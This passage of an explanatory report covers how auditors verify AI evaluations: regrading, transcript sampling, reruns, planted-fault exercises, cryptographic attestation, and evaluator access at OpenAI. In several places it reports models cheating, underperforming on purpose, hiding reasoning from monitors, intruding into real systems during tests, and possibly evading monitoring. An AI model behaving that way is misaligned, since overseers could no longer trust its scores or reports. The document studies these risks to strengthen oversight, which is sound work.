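In July 2026, nine governments and the EU were building on the same draft through a common body, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose guide is *Best Practice* (2026). NIST has moved on to other topics. In July it published draft templates in *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026). In November it released *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft on measuring uplift, the extra help that people get from AI. It is taking comments on that draft until 22 February.

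These lists overlap a good deal. For judging whether an evaluator applied a method properly, they come down to seven items.

| What the report should give | What it helps a reader judge |
|---|---|
| The claim, and a result that would have refuted it | Whether the test could have changed the conclusion |
| The exact version, settings and safeguards, and any differences from the deployed system | Whether the result applies to the system in use |
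| The harness, prompts, budget and elicitation attempts | Whether a low score may be only a lower bound |
| The grader's error rates on a sample of this system's outputs | How far grading mistakes could move the score |
| The number of runs started, excluded and scored, with results for each task | Whether exclusions or a few unusual tasks explain the score |
| The evaluators' skills, access, time and payment | Whether they could have found a problem and were free to report it |
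| The changes that would make the result obsolete | How long to rely on it |

Developers sometimes have good reasons to leave something out, since an example question could help an attacker and details of elicitation may be commercially valuable. Reed and colleagues suggest blacking out the sensitive parts, or giving the full details to an independent third party that publicly confirms whether the elicitation was sound. A company that weighs many pieces of evidence may also be unable to name a single decisive result in advance. It could still publish a set of results that would worry it, without promising to act on them automatically.

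A complete report can still be wrong, because evaluators can't disclose a fault that they haven't noticed.

### Checking the version and the plan

Suppose the airline from the earlier example hires an auditor to check a finished evaluation of its assistant. The evaluator wrote 216 booking tasks, such as moving a passenger to a later flight, and planned to run each one five times. The report gives a success rate of 70 percent, from 700 successes in 1,000 scored runs.

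The auditor first confirms which system produced these results. The International Network advises evaluators to record the model version, the provider, all the settings and the commit hash, which identifies the exact version of the code. The auditor compares these entries with the report and with the assistant on the website. A model's name isn't enough to identify the system, because one name can cover several versions. METR, for example, had access to both the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version.

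The auditor should check these entries for every run, because a system can change during an evaluation. Suppose the logs show that the provider updated the airline's model after 600 of the scored runs. The old version succeeded in 390 of those runs (65 percent) and the new one in 310 of the other 400 (77.5 percent). The reported 70 percent then describes neither version. The new version may be better, or it may have had easier tasks, so the auditor would compare the two on tasks that both attempted.

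Next, the auditor compares the run with the plan. The International Network considers it best practice to write and approve the experiments, and even a draft of the report, before getting access to the model. An evaluator who decides afterwards which runs count can choose the rule that gives the preferred result, perhaps unintentionally. When METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended on how it counted cheating, it used its usual rule for the main estimate and also published the alternatives.

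A plan is useful for this purpose only if the evaluator wrote it before the run. The date on a file or commit is weak evidence of this, since its author can change it. A copy that the evaluator sent to someone else before the run is better evidence.

The auditor also checks whether the evaluator adjusted the prompts on the same tasks used for the final score. If so, the score is probably too high, since the evaluator may have kept a prompt that happened to suit those tasks. The International Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it suggests making adjustments on 70 to 80 percent of the tasks and saving the rest for the final score.

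That would leave the airline only 43 to 65 of the 216 tasks and make the result much less precise. The International Network notes that the percentages are a rule of thumb and the absolute number of items matters more. The airline's evaluator would probably do better to write extra tasks for adjusting the prompts.

Departures from the plan aren't always faults. If a tool breaks on the first day, it makes sense to repair it and start again. The auditor looks at when the evaluator made the change, whether the evaluator already knew the results, and whether the report mentions the change.

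### Recomputing and regrading the score

The auditor then recalculates the score from the system's raw outputs, because adding up the grader's marks again would catch mistakes in the addition but not in extracting the answers. The auditor preferably does this with new code written from the protocol, since the evaluator's code would repeat any faults it has. This recalculation would have revealed the 300 empty replies in the airline's earlier evaluation. It requires both the system's logs and the grader's, which the International Network advises evaluators to keep.

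Li and colleagues kept a log of faults when they audited their own scoring code. Such a log would be a good place for an outside auditor to start, because repairing one part of the code can introduce a fault in another.

Recomputing doesn't show whether the grader's judgments were right, so someone has to regrade a sample by hand. The sample should include successes and failures, and the person regrading shouldn't see the original marks. Suppose the auditor regrades 100 of the airline's 700 successes and 100 of its 300 failures. Ten of the successes turn out to be failures, and 20 of the failures turn out to be successes. The corrected success rate is:

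(700 × 0.90 + 300 × 0.20) / 1,000 = 69 percent

The 95 percent confidence interval is roughly 65 to 73 percent, which is consistent with the reported 70 percent. But the grader probably got about 130 of the 1,000 runs wrong, 70 in one direction and 60 in the other. An auditor who confirmed only the total would miss these errors, because they nearly cancel there, but they might not cancel for a particular kind of booking or for a competitor's assistant.

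Regrading can also show that the grader's rule is too narrow. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes running an AI agent on a small set of real software tasks. The agent's code often passed all the automated tests but very rarely passed human review. The automated marks correctly recorded which tests the code passed, but they were poor evidence that the code was usable.

An auditor also needs to check the answer key. The Princeton researchers found grading errors in τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. These errors had made agents look overconfident, because agents that were rightly sure of their answers were marked wrong. On a subset of tasks without the known errors, nearly all the agents were better at predicting their own success.

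### How many transcripts to read

Regrading an output mainly checks the result, while reading the transcript shows how the system got there. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), a guide from AISI and its US counterpart, notes that transcripts can also reveal problems outside the model's control, such as unclear instructions or missing tools. Few auditors can read every transcript, so they need to know how many to sample.

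If a fault affects 2 percent of runs, an auditor must read 149 randomly chosen transcripts to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.98¹⁴⁹ is just over 0.95). The same calculation applies to a red-team test in which no attack succeeds. Rarer faults require larger samples.

| Share of runs with the fault | Transcripts for a 95 percent chance of seeing it |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 29 |
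| 5 percent | 59 |
| 2 percent | 149 |
| 1 percent | 299 |
| 0.1 percent | 2,995 |

Reading 149 transcripts at ten minutes each takes about 25 hours, and long agent runs may take much longer. An auditor can read slightly fewer transcripts if there are few runs in total. For example, 129 are enough if ten of 500 runs have the fault.

These figures assume that the auditor notices the fault in every sampled run that contains it. If the auditor notices it only 70 percent of the time, the sample needed to find a fault that occurs in 2 percent of runs grows from 149 to 213. The sample must also be random. If the auditor reads only the airline's first 149 runs, they may cover just 30 of the 216 tasks, and the auditor would miss any fault that occurs only in the others.

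Some serious faults are too rare for random sampling to find reliably. Anthropic found six intrusions into real systems among 141,006 test runs. A random sample of 149 runs would have had less than a 1 percent chance of including any of them. To find such cases, an auditor has to search all the transcripts automatically for signs such as connections to outside addresses.

Auditors can also have a language model search transcripts for cheating or refusals. The International Network advises checking the model's findings against human judgments on a representative sample, which should include transcripts the model did not flag. The Network also recommends reading failed and unusual runs. This is a good way to find faults, but it can't show how common they are, so auditors also need a random sample.

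The Princeton researchers used a language model in this way on customer-service tasks. It checked each transcript against rules, such as charging the correct amount and verifying the customer's identity, then quoted the evidence for each violation and rated its severity. Their wider study covers 14 models and more than 500 benchmark runs, and they publish its results on the website of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents.

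For every model, the most common violations were incorrect charges or refunds. The final accuracy scores did not show this. The airline could have the same problem if its assistant moved a passenger to the right flight but charged the wrong fee, and a grader that checked only the flight passed the result. The quotations let a person quickly confirm a violation, but they don't help find violations the language model missed.

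Public transcripts would let outsiders do this work too. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) proposes that developers release them by default with new models, anonymised or restricted to independent evaluators where necessary. It also calls for a public list of each benchmark's known problems, because findings are now scattered across papers, blogs and social media. Auditors could then start with the faults others have already found.

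### Accounting for excluded runs

The airline's evaluator planned 1,080 runs, but the report counts only 1,000. The auditor has to find out what happened to the other 80. If the log shows that 50 timed out and the evaluator disqualified 30, all 80 are accounted for, but the success rate still depends on how they are counted. It would be 64.8 percent (700 of 1,080) if they all counted as failures and 72.2 percent (780 of 1,080) if they all counted as successes.

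The reasons for the exclusions can narrow this range. A run that timed out because the evaluator's server was down is not evidence about the assistant, and it is best to repeat it. But if the assistant caused the timeout by repeatedly looking up the same booking, the run is a failure, as it would be for a customer. The auditor should also check whether the evaluator applied the same rule to successful runs, because an evaluator who investigates only disappointing results will find reasons to exclude failures while leaving lucky successes in the score.

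Runs can also be missing from the log. An auditor can check for this by comparing the logs with the provider's bill. If the provider charged for 130 million tokens and the logs contain only 100 million, the evaluator should be able to explain the difference. The International Network also recommends labelling every run as a debugging, development or final run, which makes it harder to relabel a bad final run as a debugging or development run.

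### METR's assurance checklist

Some facts that affect a result, such as how the developer trained the model, do not appear in the records of the run. A model's written reasoning can reveal that it is cheating or underperforming on purpose. But if the developer penalised suspicious reasoning in training, the model may have learned to leave it out, so an auditor could read every transcript and still miss the cheating or underperformance.

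When METR evaluated GPT-5 in the summer of 2025, it asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist" about whether METR's capability measurements and monitoring results might be misleading. For the monitoring, an AI system reviewed GPT-5's reasoning. It detected many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming strategically. METR reports that OpenAI's answers increased its confidence in both the measurements and the monitoring results.

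This was a sensible addition, because METR's tests alone could not rule out that something in the model's development had distorted the results. But the answers came from OpenAI, the company whose model METR was testing, and the transcripts might not reveal a wrong answer. METR's added confidence therefore depends on OpenAI's honesty and on how well whoever answered knew the training process.

Written answers are still better than none. If a company made a specific statement, such as that nobody trained the model against its written reasoning, and it later turned out to be false, the company would have to explain why it said so. Developers could strengthen such answers by naming the person who checked each one and letting an auditor see the relevant training records.

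METR continued the practice in 2026 with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI updated its answers to the main claims in a METR questionnaire and told METR about incidents in which the model had misbehaved inside the company. METR welcomed this but warned that repeated rounds of training may produce models that are simply better at evading monitoring. METR considers this impossible to check in a traditional pre-release evaluation, because an evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

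## Repeating the run or proving that it took place

An auditor who works from an evaluation's records depends on whoever kept them. Repeating the evaluation reduces that dependence. But two correct runs seldom give exactly the same score, so the auditor first has to work out how large a difference chance alone could produce.

### How far apart two correct runs can be

Suppose an evaluator reports that an assistant completed 60 percent of 200 tasks, and an auditor repeats the test with 200 new tasks of the same kind. If the assistant's true success rate is 60 percent, each score has a standard error of:

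√(0.60 × 0.40 / 200) = 0.035, or 3.5 points

The difference between the two scores has a standard error √2 times as large, or 4.9 points. Two correct runs will therefore differ by at most 1.96 × 4.9 = 9.6 points in 95 percent of cases. The auditor could get 51 percent even if nobody made a mistake. A fault that lowered the score by 6 points would go unnoticed about three times in four. Reducing the 9.6-point margin to 2 points would require about 4,600 tasks in each run.

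The auditor can find smaller faults by rerunning the same 200 tasks and comparing the results task by task. If the score falls from 60 to 54 percent, for example, the choice of tasks did not contribute to the drop, because both runs used the same ones.

| | Success in the second run | Failure in the second run |
|---|---|---|
| Success in the first run | 103 tasks | 17 tasks |
| Failure in the first run | 5 tasks | 75 tasks |

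If only chance were at work, the 22 tasks with a changed result would be equally likely to change in either direction. A split at least as uneven as 17 to 5 would happen only about 1.7 percent of the time, so the auditor has good reason to suspect a fault. The totals alone would not have justified that suspicion, since a difference of 6 points is well within 9.6. The auditor can also start by reading the transcripts of the 17 tasks that changed in the same direction.

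*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this kind of question-by-question comparison between models, and it works equally well for two runs of one model. Averaging several answers to each question reduces the uncertainty further. In an example from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), which used the 164 problems of the coding benchmark HumanEval, averaging reduced the uncertainty of such a comparison to between a quarter and a half of the level with single answers.

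Pairing helps much less if the results for individual tasks are unstable. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 full runs of LiveMCPBench, a test of how well models use software tools, with the same 95 tasks and configuration. Scores ranged from 57.9 to 76.8 percent, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. Two correct runs could therefore differ by 15 points. Part of the variation came from the grader, a language model that drew up new marking criteria for each task in every run. An auditor can measure this part separately by grading the stored outputs of a single run several times.

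Published error bars may also be too narrow to use as a tolerance for repeat runs. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical evaluation software are 40 to 60 percent too small. Correct standard errors would then be 1.7 to 2.5 times as large, and an auditor who relied on the published figures would suspect faults in many sound runs. A common mistake is to treat repeated answers to the same question as answers to different questions. According to *evalci* (2026), correcting for this can more than triple the standard error.

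Sometimes a rerun differs because the auditor hasn't recreated the original conditions. *Dating the Model* (2026) found that a date hidden in the system prompt can affect a model's results. When the researchers kept the date fixed, the model gave identical outputs in every run. An auditor who repeats a test a month later may therefore be sending a different prompt without knowing it. Fixing the date isn't always enough, because the International Network warns that outputs can also vary depending on how a provider groups requests from different customers into batches.

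An auditor also should not treat the lack of a significant difference as confirmation, because a rerun of ten tasks would almost never show one and would confirm very little. A better test is to decide in advance how large a difference would matter, say 5 points, and to accept the original score only if the whole confidence interval for the difference falls within that limit. Suppose the rerun scores 1 point lower. With new tasks and a standard error of 4.9 points, the 95 percent interval runs from about 11 points lower to 9 points higher, so the rerun is inconclusive. If the auditor reruns the same tasks and only ten results change, the standard error is about 1.6 points and the interval runs from about 4 points lower to 2 points higher, so the rerun confirms the score.

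*A Calibrated Instrument* uses limits of this kind and also compares two samples from the same model to see how much the model's own outputs vary. Auditors could likewise run the test twice with their own set-up before comparing either run with the evaluator's.

### What laboratories found when they ran the same tests

In October and November 2024, government institutes in the US, the UK and Singapore tested the same open-weight model, Llama-3.1 405B, on the same benchmarks. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), since renamed, published the results. The benchmarks included GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and SQuAD2.0, a reading comprehension test that includes questions the text doesn't answer. SQuAD2.0's F1 score combines the share of the model's answer that is correct with the share of the correct answer that the model gave.

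| Institute | GSM8K (percent correct) | SQuAD2.0 (F1 score) | Prompts for SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, later corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 | Four worked examples, basic instructions |
| UK | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | No examples, basic instructions |
| US | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | No examples, detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning |

On GSM8K, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and asked for step-by-step reasoning. Singapore and the US used the same examples, yet their first scores differed by 6.5 points. Repeating the test revealed this gap, but the institutes needed the logs to explain it. They shared their code and output logs, read the transcripts together, and traced the gap to how the software extracted answers and to the limit on the model's reasoning tokens.

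After the correction, the UK and US scores still differed by 1.6 points. If the figures after the ± signs are standard errors, the standard error of this difference is about 0.8 points, or less if both institutes used the same questions. The institutes' methods may therefore still have differed slightly.

The gap of more than 9 points on SQuAD2.0 arose because the institutes had deliberately written different prompts to see how much this mattered. The gap on GSM8K was due to a fault, but someone who saw only the scores could not have told that the two gaps had different causes.

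Later exercises were larger but compared the laboratories less directly. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Government, 2025) describes the second, led by Singapore, Japan and the UK, which tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third, which covered AI agents. Singapore ran the main tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, while other institutes translated the tasks and judged the results in their own languages. For the hacking tests, the UK, the EU and Australia first agreed on a common baseline, and then each varied different settings. The results are therefore better evidence about those settings than about differences between laboratories.

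Human annotators differed in how they judged the agents' behaviour. Some gave almost every transcript either a pass or a fail, while others more often marked transcripts as impossible to assess. This may explain why one model's pass rate in English is 57.1 percent in the chapter on Farsi and 60 percent in the chapter on French. The two language models used as graders disagreed with the human annotators much more, one on 15 to 36 percent of tasks and the other on 23 to 41 percent, depending on the language.

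Results on the hacking tests can vary widely between attempts. The two models each attempted all 79 hacking tasks in the Intercode benchmark ten times. One model had mixed results on 39 tasks and the other on 45, so an auditor who compared single attempts would see many changes even without a fault. Seah and colleagues found that uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and changed little after that.

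Repeating a run can't reveal a fault that both runs share. Both models failed one Intercode task in all ten attempts. In the example the testers examined, the practice computer could not download a file that opened normally in a web browser. Another task told the models to use a file called "encrypt.txt" when its real name was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Reruns with the same files would have confirmed these low scores. A keyword search found signs of such environment faults in 13 percent of one model's failed attempts and 40 percent of the other's. The search doesn't show how many of these attempts would otherwise have succeeded, because the models could sometimes work around the problem.

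Rerunning an evaluation doesn't check the text of the report either. In their detailed results, Seah and colleagues write that higher temperatures reduced Model E's success rate and hardly affected Model F's, but their summary of key findings swaps the two models. An auditor would notice this only by comparing the summary with the results.

In its July 2026 guide, the International Network recommends comparing early results with the developer's scores or other published scores and investigating large discrepancies. The guide leaves out red-teaming and does not cover agents in detail. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network plans further guidance, particularly on agents.

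### How MLPerf checks that submitters followed the method

MLPerf is a set of benchmarks that measure how fast computer systems run AI models. The industry consortium MLCommons manages them, and chip makers submit results they can use in marketing. The rules fix the model and the accuracy it must reach, so checking a result can focus on whether the submitter carried out the method correctly.

Submitters check part of this themselves. MLCommons expects a submission to contain a description of the system, logs of the speed and accuracy runs, and logs of the compliance tests, which are special runs that check for violations of the rules. The instructions from MLPerf describe how a compliance test works:

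1. The submitter places a configuration file for the test in the working folder.
2. LoadGen, the program that sends queries to the system and measures its speed, reads the file and runs the compliance test.
3. A script checks whether the speed, the accuracy or both meet expectations, and copies the logs into the required folders.
4. The submitter deletes the configuration file, so that later runs don't accidentally use the test mode.
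5. The submitter uploads the logs. Without them the submission is invalid.

An audit goes further, because someone else repeats the work. Jiang (2022), in *MLPerf-Inference Audit Guidelines*, sets out the procedure:

1. **Access:** The auditor signs a confidentiality agreement and connects to the submitter's system remotely. If that isn't possible, the auditor watches a shared screen and tells the submitter which commands to enter.
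2. **Hardware:** The auditor compares the processor, memory, storage, accelerator chips and network card with the description in the submission.
3. **Software:** The submitter downloads the code from the original submission. The auditor checks the versions of the operating system, drivers and other software, and records any important changes. The submitter must explain discrepancies in writing.
4. **Rerun:** The auditor chooses some or all of the benchmarks, at random if desired, and repeats them with the submitter's help.
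5. **Comparison:** The new speed should be close to the submitted one. By convention, MLPerf treats a difference of 2 percent as material. The run must also reach the required accuracy, and the auditor can ask for more compliance tests.
6. **Code inspection:** The submitter explains how the software prepares the data, runs the model and processes the results. The auditor looks for forbidden shortcuts.

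A session takes at least four hours and can last several days. To check whether the software returns stored answers instead of running the model, the auditor can ask the submitter to damage the model slightly, for instance by removing a layer. If the software runs the model, accuracy should become poor while speed stays about the same. If accuracy stays high, the answers are coming from somewhere else.

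The procedure is limited because the auditor works on a machine that the submitter controls and often depends on the submitter's explanations. The confidentiality agreement may also keep outsiders from seeing the details. But some submitters make it easier for others to repeat their results. *Reproducing the AMD MLPerf Inference v6.0 Submission Result* (Arunachalam, Hodak and colleagues, 2026) gives instructions for reproducing the chip maker AMD's results on systems from different vendors.

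AI evaluators could adopt most of these steps, but not the 2 percent tolerance. Speed varies little between runs because it is an average over a very large number of operations, but evaluation scores can vary more. For a score of 60 percent, a 2 percent tolerance is 1.2 points. If each run used 200 new tasks, about 80 percent of correct reruns would differ from the original score by more than that.

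The damaged model would be easy to adapt. The evaluator in the earlier airline example could have replaced the assistant with a program that returned only empty replies. A perfect safety score for this program would have exposed the fault in the grader before the real test began.

### Planting faults to measure how many an evaluator finds

A positive control, which shows whether a red team can find a known weakness, can also test other evaluators and auditors. The tester gives them several systems, only some of which have a known defect, and counts how many of the defects they find. The airline could prepare one version of its assistant that reveals a stranger's itinerary to a customer who claims to be a relative, and another that charges the wrong fee after a flight change. To test an auditor, the airline could plant faults in the records of a run, such as a changed model version or several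 missing transcripts.

This produces a detection rate, which determines how much a clean result means. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 systems have a serious defect and that the method never raises a false alarm. If it finds 60 percent of defects, 40 defective systems and all 900 sound ones get a clean result. The probability that a system with a clean result has the defect is:

40 / (40 + 900) = 4.3 percent

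If the method finds 95 percent of defects, only 5 defective systems get a clean result, and the probability of a defect after a clean result falls to 5 / 905, or 0.6 percent. Both methods reduce the original risk of 10 percent, but the remaining risk is almost eight times as high with the weaker one. It also depends on how likely the defect was before the test.

| Probability of a defect before the test | After a clean result, if the method finds 60 percent of defects | After a clean result, if the method finds 95 percent of defects |
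|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 0.4 percent | 0.05 percent |
| 10 percent | 4.3 percent | 0.6 percent |
| 50 percent | 28.6 percent | 4.8 percent |

False alarms matter too, as they do for automatic graders, so the exercise needs sound systems as well as defective ones. If the method that finds 60 percent of defects also flags 20 percent of the 900 sound systems, three out of four of its flags are wrong.

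A small exercise, like a few campaigns against a positive control, gives only a rough estimate of the detection rate. Even if an evaluator finds 19 of 20 planted defects, the true rate could be as low as about 75 percent. A clean result would then reduce the 10 percent risk only to 2.7 percent, not to 0.6 percent.

It is harder to know whether planted defects resemble real ones. Whoever plants them has to think of them first, so the exercise can't include kinds that nobody has imagined. Evaluators who know they are taking part in an exercise may also search more carefully than usual. One remedy is to slip the defective systems into their ordinary work, with their managers' agreement.

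The third joint exercise contained something close to a planted fault. To test the agents' robustness, the testers removed a tool for running Python programs but left the mention of it in the instructions. Both agents often worked around this, for example by running Python from the command line. In the main statistical analysis, removing a tool had no significant effect on the success rate. But on Intercode, removing the Python tool increased token use 13-fold for one model and 120-fold for the other. An auditor who checked token use could hardly have overlooked the missing tool, but might have missed it by looking only at scores.

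Detection rates would also help settle disagreements about alignment tests, such as METR's doubts about the sensitivity of Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6. A developer could train some copies of a model to sabotage code in particular ways, mix them with ordinary copies and give them all to the assessment team. If the developer published how many of the sabotaging copies the team found, readers could judge the tests' sensitivity from a measurement rather than from opinions alone.

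The detection rate for planted tendencies may not hold for natural ones. A model that has learned sabotage from a set of examples may show it more openly than one that developed the tendency by itself, and a model that recognises the test may hide it. If the team finds 95 percent of the planted tendencies but would find only 60 percent of natural ones, a clean result leaves a risk of 4.3 percent, but the developer would report 0.6 percent. A poor detection rate is therefore easier to interpret than a good one, because a team that misses obvious planted tendencies will probably miss subtler ones too.

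### Proving that a run took place

Repeating a run requires money and access to the model. Computer scientists have developed two ways to prove that a particular run took place, so that outsiders don't have to repeat it or see the model's weights. Both use hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a file. Any change to the file changes the hash, and it is practically impossible to make another file with the same hash. A developer can publish the hash of a model's weights to commit to that exact model while keeping the weights secret.

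Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use secure hardware. Some processors can run a program in an enclave, a sealed and encrypted part of the computer whose contents even the computer's owner can't read. The audit has four steps:

1. The enclave starts, and its chip signs a statement about which software is running inside. The developer and the auditor check this statement.
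2. The developer uploads the encrypted model, and the auditor uploads the encrypted test code and questions. Neither can see what the other has uploaded.
3. The enclave runs the test and calculates one overall result.
4. The chip signs a certificate that links the result to the hashes of the model, the code and the questions. The enclave publishes the certificate in a public log.

A user can later talk to the model in another enclave, which checks that the model's hash matches the one in the certificate. This check would also prevent honest mistakes, such as deploying the wrong version or confusing the results of two audits. The statistical tests of model identity described earlier can only make such mistakes unlikely.

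Schnabl and colleagues tested a version of Llama-3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and had to compress its weights to 4 bits because the enclave had little memory. The compressed model answered 51.4 percent of MMLU questions correctly, compared with 58.9 percent for the 16-bit version on an ordinary graphics processor (GPU). The system can certify that the compressed model came from the original, but the two may behave differently, so the certified score may not apply to the original.

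The enclave was also slow and expensive. It processed 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on the GPU, so 100,000 tokens would take about 15 hours instead of 8 minutes. A single attempt with 100 million tokens, the largest budget in AISI's hacking tests, would take about 20 months in the enclave. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues give the extra cost as 21.7 times, but this matches their figure for an ordinary processor without an enclave. They expect GPUs with built-in enclaves to reduce the overhead to about five times.

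In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) use mathematics instead of special hardware. A zkSNARK is a short proof that someone carried out a calculation correctly, and it doesn't reveal the secret numbers in the calculation, which here are the model's weights.

1. The developer converts the model into a fixed sequence of mathematical operations. This produces one key for making proofs and another for checking them.
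2. The model answers the test questions in the normal way.
3. For each answer, the developer calculates a proof that a model with the published hash gives this answer to this question.
4. The developer publishes the proofs together, and anyone with the checking key can verify them.

In the simplest version, the verifier sees all the questions and answers and can calculate the score. With an additional proof, the developer can reveal only the score. In both versions the verifier learns the general design of the model, but not its weights.

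Checking a proof is quick, but making one requires far more computation than running the model. A language model needs a separate proof for every token it generates. The largest kind of language model South and colleagues tested was nanoGPT, a small model patterned on 2019's GPT-2, and they ran it on only a sample of a coding benchmark. Schnabl and colleagues describe this approach as orders of magnitude slower than their own.

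| | Secure hardware | zkSNARKs |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer commits to | The hash of the model | The hash of the model |
| What the verifier sees | A signed result with the hashes of the model, code and questions | Proofs with the answers, or only a proof of the score |
| What the verifier has to trust | The maker of the hardware | The cryptography and the software that implements it |
| Largest language model in the study | Llama-3.1 8B, compressed to 4 bits | nanoGPT |

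Developers could reduce the computation that zkSNARKs require by making fewer proofs. South and colleagues suggest that a provider reply to users immediately and calculate a proof only when someone challenges a reply. By the same calculation as for sampling transcripts, 29 random challenges would have a 95 percent chance of catching a provider that used another model for 10 percent of its replies. Providers could still substitute models, but those that expected challenges would take a considerable risk in doing so. They would also have to store the details of each reply, and random sampling makes the proofs more complicated.

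Neither study offers a practical system for leading models, which are far larger and often run for millions of tokens. Secure hardware enclaves look more promising because their overhead is much smaller. But everyone involved has to trust the manufacturer, and researchers have found ways to attack the enclaves. Running the audit on hardware from several manufacturers would make a false result harder to produce, though a weakness in any one manufacturer's hardware could then leak the model or the questions.

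Like a single published red-team run, a certificate doesn't show how many other runs there were, so the rules would have to require every run to appear in the public log.

Both methods prove that particular code ran on a particular model and produced a particular result, but not that the code was the right test or that it worked properly. If the airline's evaluator had used an enclave, the grader would still have counted the 300 empty replies as refusals, and the chip would have signed the score of 98 percent.

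## Access, independence and legal duties

An auditor can read transcripts, rerun a test or inspect the code only if someone grants access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading AI developers usually grant this access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see. These terms determine which faults an auditor can find and which of them the public hears about.

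### What each kind of access lets an auditor check

| Access | What the auditor can check | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Published report | Whether the conclusion follows from the stated results | Whether the results are correct |
| API | Whether a rerun gives a similar score, and whether the model seems to be the same one | What happened in the original run |
| Logs and transcripts | Versions, settings, excluded runs, extracted answers and grades | Runs that nobody logged |
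| Internal code and deployment records | Whether the harness worked as described, and whether the tested prompts and filters match those in use | Whether staff follow the written procedures |
| Staff | What they tried and dropped, and how they made decisions | Whatever staff don't know or won't say |

An auditor with only API access might rerun the airline's safety test, get a different score and suspect a fault, but would need the logs to find the 300 empty replies. Brundage and colleagues warn that a sound audit of a company's best-known product can still mislead, because that product may be its best-controlled one, while its internal tools have wider permissions.

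One proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. It acknowledges that the cost estimates in the table are very uncertain.

| Level | Time and cost | Typical access | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000 to $600,000 | API access to several versions, with and without safety classifiers, and a few internal documents | Gaps between the documents and actual practice |
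| AAL-2, moderate | Months, about $1 million or more | Some access to the model's internals, samples of logs, and interviews with staff | Faults in areas the auditor didn't sample, and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, several million dollars a year | All models, training data and relevant internal communications | Very sophisticated deception |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Entirely new ways to evade detection |

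At AAL-1, auditors run their own tests but mostly accept the company's statements without verifying them. AAL-2 is the first level at which they check how the company applied its methods. They rerun a sample of its internal evaluations to see whether it followed the methods it described, and they confirm that the audited model is the one users get. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable immediately, AAL-2 achievable by the middle of the year, and the two higher levels not yet feasible.

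Both AAL-2 checks can miss problems. If a company ran 40 evaluations, two of them badly, an auditor who reruns five at random has only a 24 percent chance of picking at least one of the two. Statistical tests of the model's identity can miss a changed filter, so the auditor would also have to compare the deployment records with the tested settings.

The paper's contributors include people from METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that could be paid to do such audits, so they have a financial interest in the proposal. But they are probably right about the sampling and matching, because an auditor who skips both has to trust the company on the two points that matter most here.

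### The terms of two engagements at OpenAI

METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol through an API, under a standard non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve METR's post about the results. METR says in a footnote that both sides informally understood the review to be about confidential information, and that it led to no changes in the conclusions or tone. METR was free to publish anything that depended only on public information.

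OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore tells readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". Nothing suggests that OpenAI abused this right, and METR deserves credit for explaining it. But OpenAI also had to approve the post in which METR assures readers that the review changed nothing important.

The second engagement gave outsiders much deeper access. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI to review its system for monitoring its own AI agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. They worked on company devices that never left the premises, and OpenAI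 staff accompanied them on site.

OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary on 22 October, from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. The evaluators could not independently reveal whether OpenAI had redacted anything, although they could reveal a company's redactions in some earlier evaluations. According to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, the evaluators said the pilot was never meant to give the public full transparency about the system, and they expected later evaluations to be more open.

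OpenAI also told the evaluators that it had fixed the problems affecting its production safeguards, but the engagement ended before anyone outside the company had verified this. Readers similarly lacked outside verification of the GPT-5.5 safeguards that AISI could not retest.

The pilot gave the evaluators more access than the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation did, but the public could check less of the result. If the findings stay private, deep access mainly helps the company. Some secrecy was reasonable here, since a detailed account of a monitoring system could help people evade it. But evaluators can still tell readers whether the withheld information was important to their conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a study of four developers, says that no further redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. The pilot's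 summary gives no such assurance.

### Embedded evaluators

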